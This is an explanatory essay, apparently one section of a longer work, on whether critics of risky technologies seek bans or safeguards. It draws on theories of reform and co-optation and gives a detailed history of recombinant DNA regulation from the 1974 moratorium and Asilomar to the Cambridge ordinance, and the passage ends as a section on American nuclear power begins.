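# Why critics of risky technologies seek reform rather than abolition, and what the choice costs them

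## Bans, moratoria and safeguards, and how to judge what a movement won

People who think a technology is dangerous can ask governments, companies or scientists to stop it, or they can ask for rules that make it safer. People who agreed about the danger have disagreed over which to demand for nuclear power since the 1950s, recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms) since the early 1970s, genetically modified crops since the 1990s and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

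*Abolition* is the demand that a technology, or a whole use of it, end or never begin. *Reform* is the demand that it go ahead only under rules that make it safer or fairer. A critic might settle for reform because a legislature that would never close down an industry may well agree to inspect it, and officials tend to give more time to people who propose amendments than to people who protest. Reform may later work against the critic, because the company can cite the rules as proof that its product is safe, and a critic who helped draft them is badly placed to complain. Some critics do seek abolition. Austrian opponents of nuclear power campaigned for a ban and got one, and some campaigners now want a ban on the most advanced AI.

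### The range of demands

A safeguard, the mildest demand, is a rule, test, label or design requirement that limits harm without stopping the technology. A 2016 American law, for example, makes food companies disclose genetically modified ingredients. A moratorium is a temporary halt, with or without a fixed end. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments until they understood the hazards better. A conditional ban stays in force until a stated condition is met. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Abolition is a ban with no condition for lifting it. Austria's parliament outlawed nuclear power stations in 1978, after voters had narrowly rejected the country's only one.

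A de facto ban occurs when delay, cost or refused approvals halt a technology without any formal decision to ban it. Between 1998 and 2004, for example, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, though it had passed no law against them.

These categories overlap. Californian legislators wrote a condition about waste that sounds like a safeguard, but it worked as a ban because the United States still had no permanent repository decades later. A safety standard can also work as a ban if it adds enough to the price of a plant. Bans can also be temporary. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament resolved to close every reactor by 2010, but in 2010 it voted to let power companies build replacements.

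Campaigners' own terms are not much help here either. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaigning organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a "prohibition" on AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI would be safe and strong public support for building it, so it is a conditional ban. It is more useful to ask what would have to happen before the technology could proceed, and who would decide that it had happened.

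### Whether a reform strengthens what it reforms

The choice of what to demand rests on an older argument on the political left about whether partial victories help or hinder larger change. The Austrian-French writer André Gorz addressed it in *A Strategy for Labor*, published in French in 1964 and in English in 1967, according to Democracy Uprising's *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (2021). Some labour leaders feared that any partial victory for workers "will reinforce the system and render it more bearable", in the words of a passage the article quotes. Gorz thought this fear was a failure of strategy, because people who refuse every gain short of their final goal have no way to reach it.

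André Gorz divided reforms into two sorts. A reformist reform stays within what the existing system can accommodate. A non-reformist reform starts from what people need and shifts power to those who win it, so that they are better placed to win the next one. Jacobin's *André Gorz’s Non-Reformist Reforms Show How We Can Transform the World Today* (2021) describes non-reformist reforms as immediate gains that also build strength for a wider struggle. By this distinction, a company's promise to test its own risky product would be a reformist safeguard, while a law that lets outside inspectors see the results and halt the work would be a non-reformist one, because it would leave critics stronger than before.

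In *Ecology as Politics*, Gorz later asked environmentalists whether they wanted "a capitalism adapted to ecological constraints" or a revolution that changed how people live with one another and with nature. He would not accept the reply that the planet had to come first and the question could wait, because survival in a world managed throughout by experts might not be worth much. The value of a reform depends on what critics object to. A stronger containment building gives something to a person who opposes nuclear power because a reactor might melt down, but nothing to one who opposes it because it needs guards, secrecy and a large central state.

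The Norwegian sociologist Thomas Mathiesen developed a stricter version of the distinction through a campaign against prisons. In 1968 he helped found KROM, an association of prisoners, academics and others, and his book *The Politics of Abolition* (1974) draws on its experience. Mathiesen argued that reforms that improve a prison give it fresh legitimacy and make it harder to get rid of. He called these "positive" reforms and preferred "negative" ones, which take away something the system needs. Norway's repeal of forced labour for vagrants in 1970 was a negative reform, and KROM had pressed for it without waiting for anyone to design a substitute.

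Mathiesen also had an explanation for why officials so often ask critics for an alternative. If the alternative fits the system's existing aims, the critic becomes an adviser, and if it is wholly foreign to those aims, officials can dismiss the critic as irrelevant. He advised movements to leave the alternative "unfinished", so that they could keep opposing the system while still competing with it.

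In technology, a thicker containment building would be a positive reform. Repeal of the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 American law that limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, would be a negative one, because companies had wanted that limit before they would build. Both writers' tests are hard to apply because they depend on what happens afterwards. Strict licensing may reassure the public and secure an industry for decades, or it may make plants too expensive to build, and the people who vote for it cannot know which.

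### Co-optation

Mathiesen's critic who becomes an adviser is an example of what sociologists call co-optation. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) established the term in the field. The book studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 to build dams, produce electricity and fertiliser, and develop a poor region of the American South. The new federal agency needed local support, so its leaders professed a "grass-roots" policy and ran their farm programmes through the state agricultural colleges. These colleges had close ties to the Farm Bureau, an organisation of mostly better-off farmers.

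Selznick defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or survival. He distinguished formal co-optation, in which the organisation shares the appearance of authority and the administrative burden, from informal co-optation, in which it gives real power to people strong enough to hurt it. The Tennessee Valley Authority co-opted the land-grant colleges informally, and this changed the Authority. Its agricultural staff adopted the colleges' outlook, black and tenant farmers got little from its programmes, and it retreated from a policy of keeping a broad strip of land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

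In Selznick's original case, the absorbed outsiders did rather well and the agency's own purposes suffered. People who now warn of co-optation fear the reverse, that the target will take in a movement's people or language while conceding little of substance. The later meaning is the useful one for critics of technology, but Selznick's case shows that outsiders brought into an organisation can gain real influence, depending on what they could do to it if it refused. Historians have also disputed his account. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the Authority's early years published by SUNY Press, puts conflict and "ruthless domination" at the centre, which would make the story less one of absorption than of one coalition defeating another.

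### What radicals do to moderates

Reformers and abolitionists often belong to the same movement, and each group's demands can make outsiders more or less receptive to the other's. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who studied the American civil rights movement, named this the radical flank effect.

The textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* describes how radicals can help moderates. Officials who dread dealing with radicals become more willing to bargain with moderates, and outside donors give the moderates more money. The moderates may also raise their own demands. In the 1950s, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) seemed so radical to white authorities in the Deep South that they drove it underground. Once younger groups began sit-ins in the early 1960s, the NAACP looked moderate by comparison without having to change, and contributions to it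 rose tenfold over the next several years.

Radicals harm a movement when they discredit everyone who shares their cause. Opponents treat the most extreme demand as the real one and the modest proposal as a first step towards it. Something similar happened to the Townsend Plan, a 1930s movement for a pension of $200 a month for Americans aged sixty or over. The figure attracted hundreds of thousands of supporters. But *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reviews evidence that opponents also used it to turn the public against the more modest pension bills that the movement itself sponsored. The movement never won the $200 pension, but it did influence the passage of the Social Security Act in 1935. The large demand therefore seems to have helped put pensions on the agenda while hurting the movement's own bills.

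### Gamson's two tests

Whether the Townsend Plan succeeded depends on how one defines success, and the sociologist William Gamson proposed the best-known way to judge it. *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) follows 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and applies two tests to each. A group won acceptance if its antagonists came to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". It won new advantages if the people it spoke for gained benefits during the challenge or in its aftermath. A group can pass either test without the other, so there are four possible outcomes.

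| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **No acceptance** | Pre-emption | Collapse |

Suppose campaigners want outside testing of a product. A ministry co-opts them if it gives them a seat on its advisory committee but orders no tests. It pre-empts them, in Gamson's sense, if it orders the tests but refuses to meet them. In law, "pre-emption" means that a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one, as when Congress's 2016 food-labelling law displaced Vermont's. From here on, "pre-emption" alone has the legal meaning, and the other outcome is called "Gamson's pre-emption".

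Gamson himself made little use of the scheme. Giugni (1998) points out in *Was It Worth the Effort?* that Gamson's statistical work mostly uses the two tests separately. Other scholars have disagreed about whether co-optation counts as a failure. Giugni cites a 1992 study that treats it as a level of success, because recognition from an opponent has some value and may lead to more.

Later researchers have moved away from both tests. Democratic governments routinely recognise most protest groups, so acceptance in Gamson's sense no longer distinguishes one group from another. Amenta and colleagues add that a test of stated goals suits a movement with one main aim, such as votes for women, but misleads when the aims are far-reaching, because a group can fail to achieve its programme and still win a great deal. They prefer to ask about collective benefits, meaning gains from which non-participants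 cannot easily be excluded. This fits technology better than Gamson's "new advantages", since a union's pay rise goes to its members, while a safer reactor also benefits people who never wanted the protesters there. A ban prevents a harm rather than conferring a new benefit in the ordinary sense, so the political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi, whose scheme Giugni describes, counts the prevention of new disadvantages as a separate type of impact.

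### Three yardsticks, and the problem of credit

Three measures allow a comparison of movements as different as Berg's biologists and the Austrian anti-nuclear campaign. Credibility is how far officials, scientists, the press and the public treat a critic as worth hearing. It is broader than Gamson's acceptance, which concerned only a group's antagonists. Co-optation, in the later sense, is how much independence critics have lost. A policy win is a law, ruling or binding decision that gives critics some of what they asked for. Amenta and colleagues divide the making of a law into getting the issue on the agenda, settling the content, passing the bill and carrying it out. Protest has most influence at the agenda stage, and a law that a movement helped to pass may later go unenforced.

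A campaign can do well by one yardstick and badly by another. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation. Greenpeace called for a boycott, drivers avoided Shell's petrol stations, above all in Germany, and within weeks the company gave up the plan. Greenpeace had stayed wholly outside the company, so co-optation was not an issue, but it lost credibility when it had to apologise for greatly overstating how much oil was left on board. The policy win came in 1998, when governments around the north-east Atlantic agreed to ban the dumping of most such structures.

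Members of the same movement can also disagree about whether it won, and no measure of success can settle this because they have different aims. A labelling law can be a victory to members who wanted labels and a defeat to those who wanted the crops gone.

The main difficulty, though, is knowing whether the movement caused the result. Even with the Brent Spar, where the sequence of boycott and retreat looks clear, Giugni notes that nobody can rule out in advance that a third party, such as a politician, changed Shell's mind. Causes are harder to separate in larger cases. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, lists interest groups, public opinion, the mass media and political parties among the forces that act on policy alongside movements. For technologies, accidents, costs and elections also matter. A meltdown, a doubling of construction costs or the arrival in government of a party that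 dislikes reactors might have stopped reactor construction without any protest. The sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data and concluded that the timing of success had nothing to do with how groups organised or what tactics they used, and that national crises mattered far more.

Groups can benefit from a policy even when they did little to win it. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians gained from the US Labor Department's affirmative action rules although their organisations had made little effort to be included, while white ethnic groups lobbied for inclusion and failed. John Skrentny, whose work Amenta and colleagues cite, traced the difference to how policy makers perceived the groups.

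Officials dislike admitting that protesters moved them, so asking them does not settle what a movement won. When the historian Melvin Small interviewed former members of the US government about the Vietnam War, he asked what they had noticed about the antiwar movement rather than whether it had influenced them. Existing comparisons of countries do not settle the question either. Researchers on anti-nuclear movements have mostly chosen places where the movement was strong, such as France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, and have seldom looked at Belgium, Canada or Japan, where it was weak. Kolb observes that this makes it almost impossible to test whether a strong movement affects a nuclear programme.

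Even so, 50 of the 54 analyses of movements that Amenta and colleagues surveyed found some positive effect, though in 47 of those 50 the effect depended on something else, such as a favourable alignment of parties. If that holds for technology, it will often be a mistake to ask whether an accident or a movement caused a policy. Kolb asks for an account of the steps by which protest became policy, not just a correlation. An accident may explain why a government acted in a particular month, but it does much less to explain why the government chose a condition about waste over a shutdown, or a label over a ban. A movement can usually make a stronger claim to credit for that choice, provided that someone can show how its proposal reached the people who wrote the law.

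## Recombinant DNA: the scientists' moratorium, Asilomar and the fight over regulation

The path from the critics' proposals to the rules on recombinant DNA is fairly easy to trace, because many of the critics helped write the rules. Molecular biologists raised the alarm in 1973 and called a partial halt in 1974. By 1976 they had helped the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, write safety rules for their own laboratories. Other scientists and some of the laboratories' neighbours thought this was a poor way to decide the matter, and the dispute moved to a city council and then to Congress.

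### What biologists were afraid of

Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from their main chromosome. To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts open a plasmid with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at one particular sequence and can leave "sticky" ends. DNA from another species, cut in the same way, sticks to those ends, and a second enzyme seals the join. The researcher then puts the enlarged ring back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides. Biologists call the plasmid the vector and the bacterium the host. A virus can also serve as the vector.

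The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, and relatives of the laboratory strain live in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to a virus that infects *E. coli*, and put the result into the bacterium. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed the experiment, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the former NIH director who issued the rules. Millions of people had already received SV40 by accident in polio vaccine, with no sign of harm. This was somewhat reassuring about the virus, but nobody knew what its genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

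The technique soon became much easier. Herbert Boyer in San Francisco and Stanley Cohen at Stanford used a new restriction enzyme to join plasmids that carried resistance to two different antibiotics, and Boyer described the work at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973. Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards, and the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In what seems to be a draft of that letter, Singer and Söll (1973) warned of new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" that might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a study committee and, if it seemed necessary, guidelines, but did not ask anyone to stop the research.

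### The moratorium of July 1974

The Academy gave the job to Berg, who met six colleagues for a day in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts "we'd tell people not to do these experiments". In July they published a letter in *Science* with eleven signatures. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment.

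Type 1 experiments would create new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they lacked, or plasmids with combinations of resistance not found in nature. Type 2 experiments would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee feared that bacteria might then spread the viral genes among people and raise the incidence of cancer. It asked scientists only to weigh their plans carefully before a third kind of work, putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, and all other research could continue. The pause was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

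They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that they might be delaying or preventing worthwhile research. No law backed the request, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that scientists observed it universally. One reason must be that nobody could dismiss the signatories as hostile to science or ignorant of the subject. They included Boyer and Cohen, whose method it was, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA. The request was also narrow, so most molecular biologists lost little by complying. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama did lose something, but he promised to stop his own type 1 experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a sixteen-page memorandum in favour of tighter restrictions.

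### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 people met for three and a half days at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had decided whom to invite. Almost all were molecular biologists, about ninety of them American. The list also included four lawyers and sixteen journalists, and the journalists had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

The meeting nearly broke down over how strict the controls should be. A working group on plasmids proposed elaborate controls, and Watson then called for ending the moratorium without them. Singer asked what had changed in six months. The solution came largely from Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, who championed biological containment, the use of bacteria and vectors so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. If escaped organisms could not survive, scientists could do much of the suspended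 work without a high-security laboratory.

The lawyers also helped unite the participants by frightening them. On the third evening they explained negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then "stiffened their resolve to close ranks". In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the biologist and historian Cobb (2025) writes that most participants saw a choice between reform and the status quo, and chose reform because they feared that federal regulation would be harsher.

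On the last morning Brenner asked for a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and nearly everyone agreed. Four or five people opposed the statement as a whole, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen said he could not support wording he had not seen. Watson and Lederberg had complained earlier that the controls went too far. No one seems to have voted against the statement because it allowed too much.

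*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and matched each level with precautions. Minimal-risk work needed little more than laboratory coats and a rule against eating at the bench, while the precautions for high-risk work included air locks, showers and treatment of all waste. Scientists were still to defer work with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, as well as cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional version of the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting closed.

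### What the organisers left off the agenda

The organisers had kept the discussion to laboratory safety. They knew that many attendees worried about biological weapons, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), but they expected the subject to cause alarm. They said they excluded it because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already dealt with it. This turned out to be a bad reason, because the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty. Cobb notes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme.

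Human genetic engineering was also off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, observed that the focus was "on the means, not the ends". The justification was practical. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), a non-scientist who attended in 1975 recalls that the leading participants agreed at a reunion twenty-five years later that the conference had succeeded only because the organisers confined it to safety. They were probably right, since virologists could quickly settle technical matters such as laboratory air pressure but had no special competence to decide whether anyone should alter human heredity.

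Commercial control hardly came up, and this omission was more awkward. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to find that Stanford and the University of California had secretly sought a patent on a key technique developed by Cohen and Boyer. Both men had asked for a worldwide pause, and through their universities they had a financial stake in what came after it. Cobb thinks that if the news had got out, the whole exercise would have looked like a way of getting rich quick. There is no sign that the patent affected what Berg's committee asked for, but the critics in this case were never independent of the future industry, and some of them were about to found it.

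### The NIH guidelines, and one experiment under them

NIH's advisory committee took over a year to turn the Asilomar statement into detailed rules. Eight of its fourteen members in July 1976 had been at Asilomar, and only one, a professor of public affairs, came from outside science and medicine. The committee consulted others and worked through three drafts. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) reports that most of the critical letters about an early draft called it too lax. The final guidelines, which Fredrickson issued on 23 June 1976, were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

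*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that each experiment needed one level of physical containment and one level of biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory, to P4, a sealed facility with air locks and showers. P3 required controlled access and lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air leaked in rather than out. Biological containment ran from EK1, which meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, to EK3. An EK2 system was a weakened version in which no more than about one in a hundred million of the vectors' genes would survive outside special laboratory conditions, and an EK3 system had also passed tests in animals.

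Suppose a researcher wanted to study a chicken gene. The quickest method was a "shotgun" experiment, in which she cut up all the bird's DNA, put the fragments into bacteria at random and searched for the colony with the right one. Since some fragments might contain unknown genes or a dormant virus, she needed P3 and EK2 containment. Once she had isolated her colony and shown that it contained nothing harmful, she could move down to P2 and EK1. If she instead purified the gene to 99 per cent before she began and showed that it was harmless, she could start one step lower, at P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

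A shotgun experiment on DNA from monkeys or other primates required either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host-vector system or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 system. By January 1977 NIH had certified no EK3 systems, and the United States had very few P4 laboratories, so the requirement was a de facto ban for most researchers. NIH also forbade some other work for the time being, including experiments with the genes for botulinum toxin and any deliberate release of a recombinant organism.

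The rules left a large gap because private companies could ignore them. They bound only scientists with NIH money (Congressional Research Service, 1982), though other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grantees.

### Critics who wanted more than safeguards

Science for the People, a left-wing organisation of scientists that grew out of the protests against the Vietnam War, had objected from the start. In an open letter to Asilomar, its members said that molecular biologists were not "capable of wisely regulating this development alone" and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a part in the decision. The meeting did not formally discuss the letter, although one signatory, Jonathan Beckwith, had led the first team to isolate a gene.

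By the autumn of 1976 the Boston members were asking for much more. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) called for an immediate national halt, in universities, companies and military laboratories, to all work that combined genes from organisms not known to exchange them naturally. The halt would end when there were democratic procedures for deciding on the research, a fresh assessment of the dangers, and alternative techniques that did not create new microorganisms. This conditional ban was demanding because the third condition required biologists to find another way of doing the work.

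The group also had a good technical argument against the NIH containment levels. NIH had set them by judging which organisms were more dangerous sources of DNA, with hardly any measurements to support that judgement. If the judgement was wrong, the experiments NIH thought safest would be the riskiest, because only good laboratory habits contained the organisms.

Other critics had objections that no containment level could meet. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements of DNA had helped to reveal its structure, wrote to *Science* in 1976 that nobody can recall a new form of life once it has escaped. He wanted a complete ban on hosts that live in human beings, which would have ruled out *E. coli*. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, feared that the research would breach a natural barrier between bacteria and higher organisms, and called for wider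 restrictions than NIH's. It did not help his credibility that Singer and Berg accused him of doing what they considered recombinant DNA experiments in his own laboratory, an accusation recorded in an archival note from the National Library of Medicine.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge and announced a public meeting about it in the classified section of a local paper, in a notice that did not mention recombinant DNA. Ruth Hubbard, a biologist at Harvard like her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald, asked whether visitors might become infected. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025), a history of the subject in the Boston area, describes how the quarrel reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, through an article in an alternative weekly. Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for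 parking. He also represented people who lived beside factories and had long complained that nobody considered their health. At the hearings he asked why such work should go on in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

In July 1976 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three more months. Scheffler describes a halt to all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People complained at the time that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The council also set up a review board of eight or nine residents (accounts differ), none of whom did biological research. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, a young academic sympathetic to Science for the People. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would.

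The board recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH rules, with some additions. Its members wrote that "the inner circles of the scientific establishment" should not settle such questions, but they treated the philosophical issues of genetic engineering as outside their brief. Vellucci still wanted a ban. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that he voted for the ordinance after his proposal failed. The ordinance passed 9–0 on 7 February 1977.

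The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the federal rules binding on everyone in the city, including companies. It required an EK2 system for every P3 experiment, so the researcher with the purified chicken gene could no longer choose P3 with EK1. It prohibited anything that NIH considered more hazardous than P3 with EK2, which ended shotgun experiments on adult monkeys. A city biohazards committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

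Time's *Doomsday* called these standards only slightly stricter than NIH's and reported that most scientists were relieved. Some of that relief may have been a radical flank effect, because an inspection committee looked mild next to the mayor's ban. But the outsiders had won a good deal. Private firms in Cambridge now had to obey rules they could ignore almost anywhere else, and non-biologists had the power to enforce them. This was a non-reformist reform by André Gorz's test, because it left residents with more power than before.

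Regulation also turned out to be good for business. Scheffler shows that biotechnology companies came to prefer Cambridge, where the argument was over and the rules were clear, to towns where it could still break out. People who had hoped to keep genetic engineering out of the city had helped make it a safe place to invest. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed regulations, and the region had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

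### Why Congress passed nothing

Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearing two months after Asilomar. He complained that the scientists were making public policy and "they were making it in private" (quoted in Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, *Germ-Line Gene Editing*). By the spring of 1977 most people in Washington expected a law. At a National Academy of Sciences forum that March, protesters sang "We shall not be cloned". They were led by Jeremy Rifkin, who later sued makers of genetically modified organisms.

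Many researchers wanted a law too, at first. Fields, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, explains that they had urged Congress to set uniform national rules because they feared a different set in every town. But they objected to Kennedy's bill, which would have created a national commission of eleven members, six of them not biologists, with power to license and inspect laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* gives the maximum fine as $10,000 a day. Researchers also worried that a federal law would leave states and cities free to add stricter rules or ban the work altogether.

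Harvard's lobbyists focused on winning federal pre-emption of local rules. The university supported a House bill from Representative Paul Rogers of Florida that had strong language on federal standards, but withdrew its support when an amendment weakened that language. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* also reports that Harley Staggers, who chaired the relevant committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Some Harvard professors accepted the public's right to check their research but kept quiet while the university lobbied against the local rules.

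By the time Congress was moving towards a law, several of the scientists who first warned of the danger had decided that the research was safe and were working to head off Kennedy's bill, an irony Sullivan notes in *Legislative the Laboratories*. Their early warnings gave them unusual credibility when they said they had overestimated the risk. The proposals became more modest. By the time Zimmerman wrote *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a summary from a House subcommittee, the plan was a two-year interim measure to extend the NIH safety rules to private work, but Congress did not pass that either.

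It is hard to say how much of this was due to the lobbying. Supporters of a law disagreed about pre-emption, and the new evidence gave doubtful members a respectable reason to wait. The Cambridge ordinance may also have mattered. It showed that a city could regulate the work without banning it, so scientists had less need for a federal law to protect them. When they stopped asking for one, the bills lost their best-informed supporters.

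### The evidence for relaxing the rules

The guidelines were meant to start strict and loosen as knowledge improved, so people argued over whether it had improved enough. Some of what was known in 1976 was reassuring. K-12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and did not normally settle in the human bowel. NIH also reasoned that foreign genes would usually slow a bacterium's growth. It calculated that a new strain that made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival would fall to one part in a million after 207 generations, or eight to nine days at one generation an hour. The obvious exception was a gene that helped its carrier, such as one for antibiotic resistance.

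In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that nobody was likely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ, even on purpose. The finding greatly influenced Congress, but it addressed only part of the original worry. K-12 might still pass its plasmids to a hardier strain before dying out, and some participants complained that the public summary glossed over this risk.

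Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested a case close to the worst that Berg's committee had imagined. Polyoma is a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in newborn rodents. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they and their colleagues put its complete DNA into K-12, fed the bacteria to mice or injected them, and looked for antibodies that would reveal an infection. Bacteria carrying the viral DNA in a plasmid infected none of the mice. When the researchers instead used a bacterial virus as the vector, carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, some injected mice became infected, but far less easily than from polyoma itself.

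They published in *Science* in March 1979, and most biologists concluded that a dangerous virus became much less dangerous when put into K-12. The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon replied in *Nature* that the experiments had not assessed all the risks. The result was strong evidence against the fear behind type 2, but one virus in one bacterium could not show much about toxins, hormones or antibiotic resistance. Rowe was also a member of the committee that had written the guidelines, so the same small group set the rules and supplied the evidence for loosening them.

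The polyoma papers came too late to explain the first substantial relaxation, which Fredrickson dates to the end of 1978. They did support the larger one in 1980, when NIH moved most experiments with K-12 down to P1.

### Wright, Krimsky and Berg on what it amounted to

The historian Susan Wright has made the fullest case against the scientists' handling of the affair, in her book *Molecular Politics* and a shorter essay on the rise and fall of the controls in America and Britain, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright 2016). She argues that the Asilomar organisers, by treating the problem as a technical one, settled in advance who was qualified to solve it. Because much scientific uncertainty remained throughout, she thinks new facts alone cannot explain why the controls ended. She emphasises the interests of elite researchers and of a young industry worried about foreign competition.

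Britain offers some support for this. The British advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, and from 1976 to 1978 British policy differed from American policy. After 1978 the two policies converged again as worries about competitiveness grew. The committee's membership therefore made a difference, but not enough to withstand commercial pressure for long.

After serving on the Cambridge board, Krimsky wrote *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), a history of the controversy. Although he had taken part in the most successful example of public control, he thought that the national trend towards self-regulation soon overtook the local debates. Scheffler disagrees, and the ninety local regulations, most of which did not exist when Krimsky was writing, are strong evidence for his view.

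Berg defended Asilomar for the rest of his life. In *Nature* in 2008 he wrote that it had allowed geneticists to "push research to its limits without endangering public health". On this view, the scientists began cautiously and relaxed as they learned more, and the harm they had feared never came. *CRISPR Democracy*, an article on gene editing in *Issues in Science and Technology*, objects that Berg assumes that scientists have a right to push research to its limits, as though technical danger were the only reason for restraint.

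His evidence is also ambiguous, because one would expect an absence of disasters whether the precautions worked or there had never been much danger. Fredrickson, who was not hostile to Asilomar, thought a fair judge should disregard the safety record entirely, because the participants could not have known it in advance. A good safety record also does not answer Wright's complaint, which is about who decided.

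The scientists had feared that lay people would panic and stop the research. But the Cambridge board, a group of lay people given four months and a proper hearing, let it continue under rules the scientists could accept. Cambridge is only one city, and it has two great research universities, but its example suggests that Berg's colleagues could have shared the decision without losing what they most wanted to protect.

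### The anniversary meeting and mirror life

Asilomar has become a byword for responsible science, and AI researchers have named their own principles after it. In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met there to discuss biotechnology. This time the organisers invited activists, social scientists and members of Indigenous peoples, and included biological weapons in the programme. There were too many subjects for a single vote, so they published twenty-seven "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of those attending. Cobb, who was there, saw the same dilemma as before, with some participants wanting particular regulations and others wanting a different kind of economy.

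Mirror life was the most interesting test of the precedent. Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. Biologists can already make some of the reversed molecules, which may be useful as drugs, but nobody has built a whole bacterium from them. If someone did, immune systems might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check.

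In December 2024 thirty-eight scientists, some of whom had hoped to build a mirror-image cell, argued in *Science* that nobody should build one without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This conditional ban went further than Berg's committee in one important respect, because it did not accept engineered weakness in the organism as a sufficient safeguard. Biological containment of that kind had allowed the scientists at Asilomar to go back to work.

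They also acted at an earlier stage. By 1974 recombinant DNA experiments had begun and a patent was on its way, whereas in 2024 nobody could make a mirror bacterium and no company depended on one. Cobb concludes that the debate over whether to develop a technology should happen before it has commercial backers. The 2025 meeting produced a plea not to treat mirror life as inevitable. Its working groups on mirror life faced the wider question of whether to seek a ban or rules for responsible use, and who should decide.

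## American nuclear power: safety critics in hearings and courts

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, who wrote rules for their own laboratories, the people who questioned the safety of American reactors in the early 1970s were outsiders. They had to argue in licensing hearings and courtrooms with a federal agency that wanted the reactors built.

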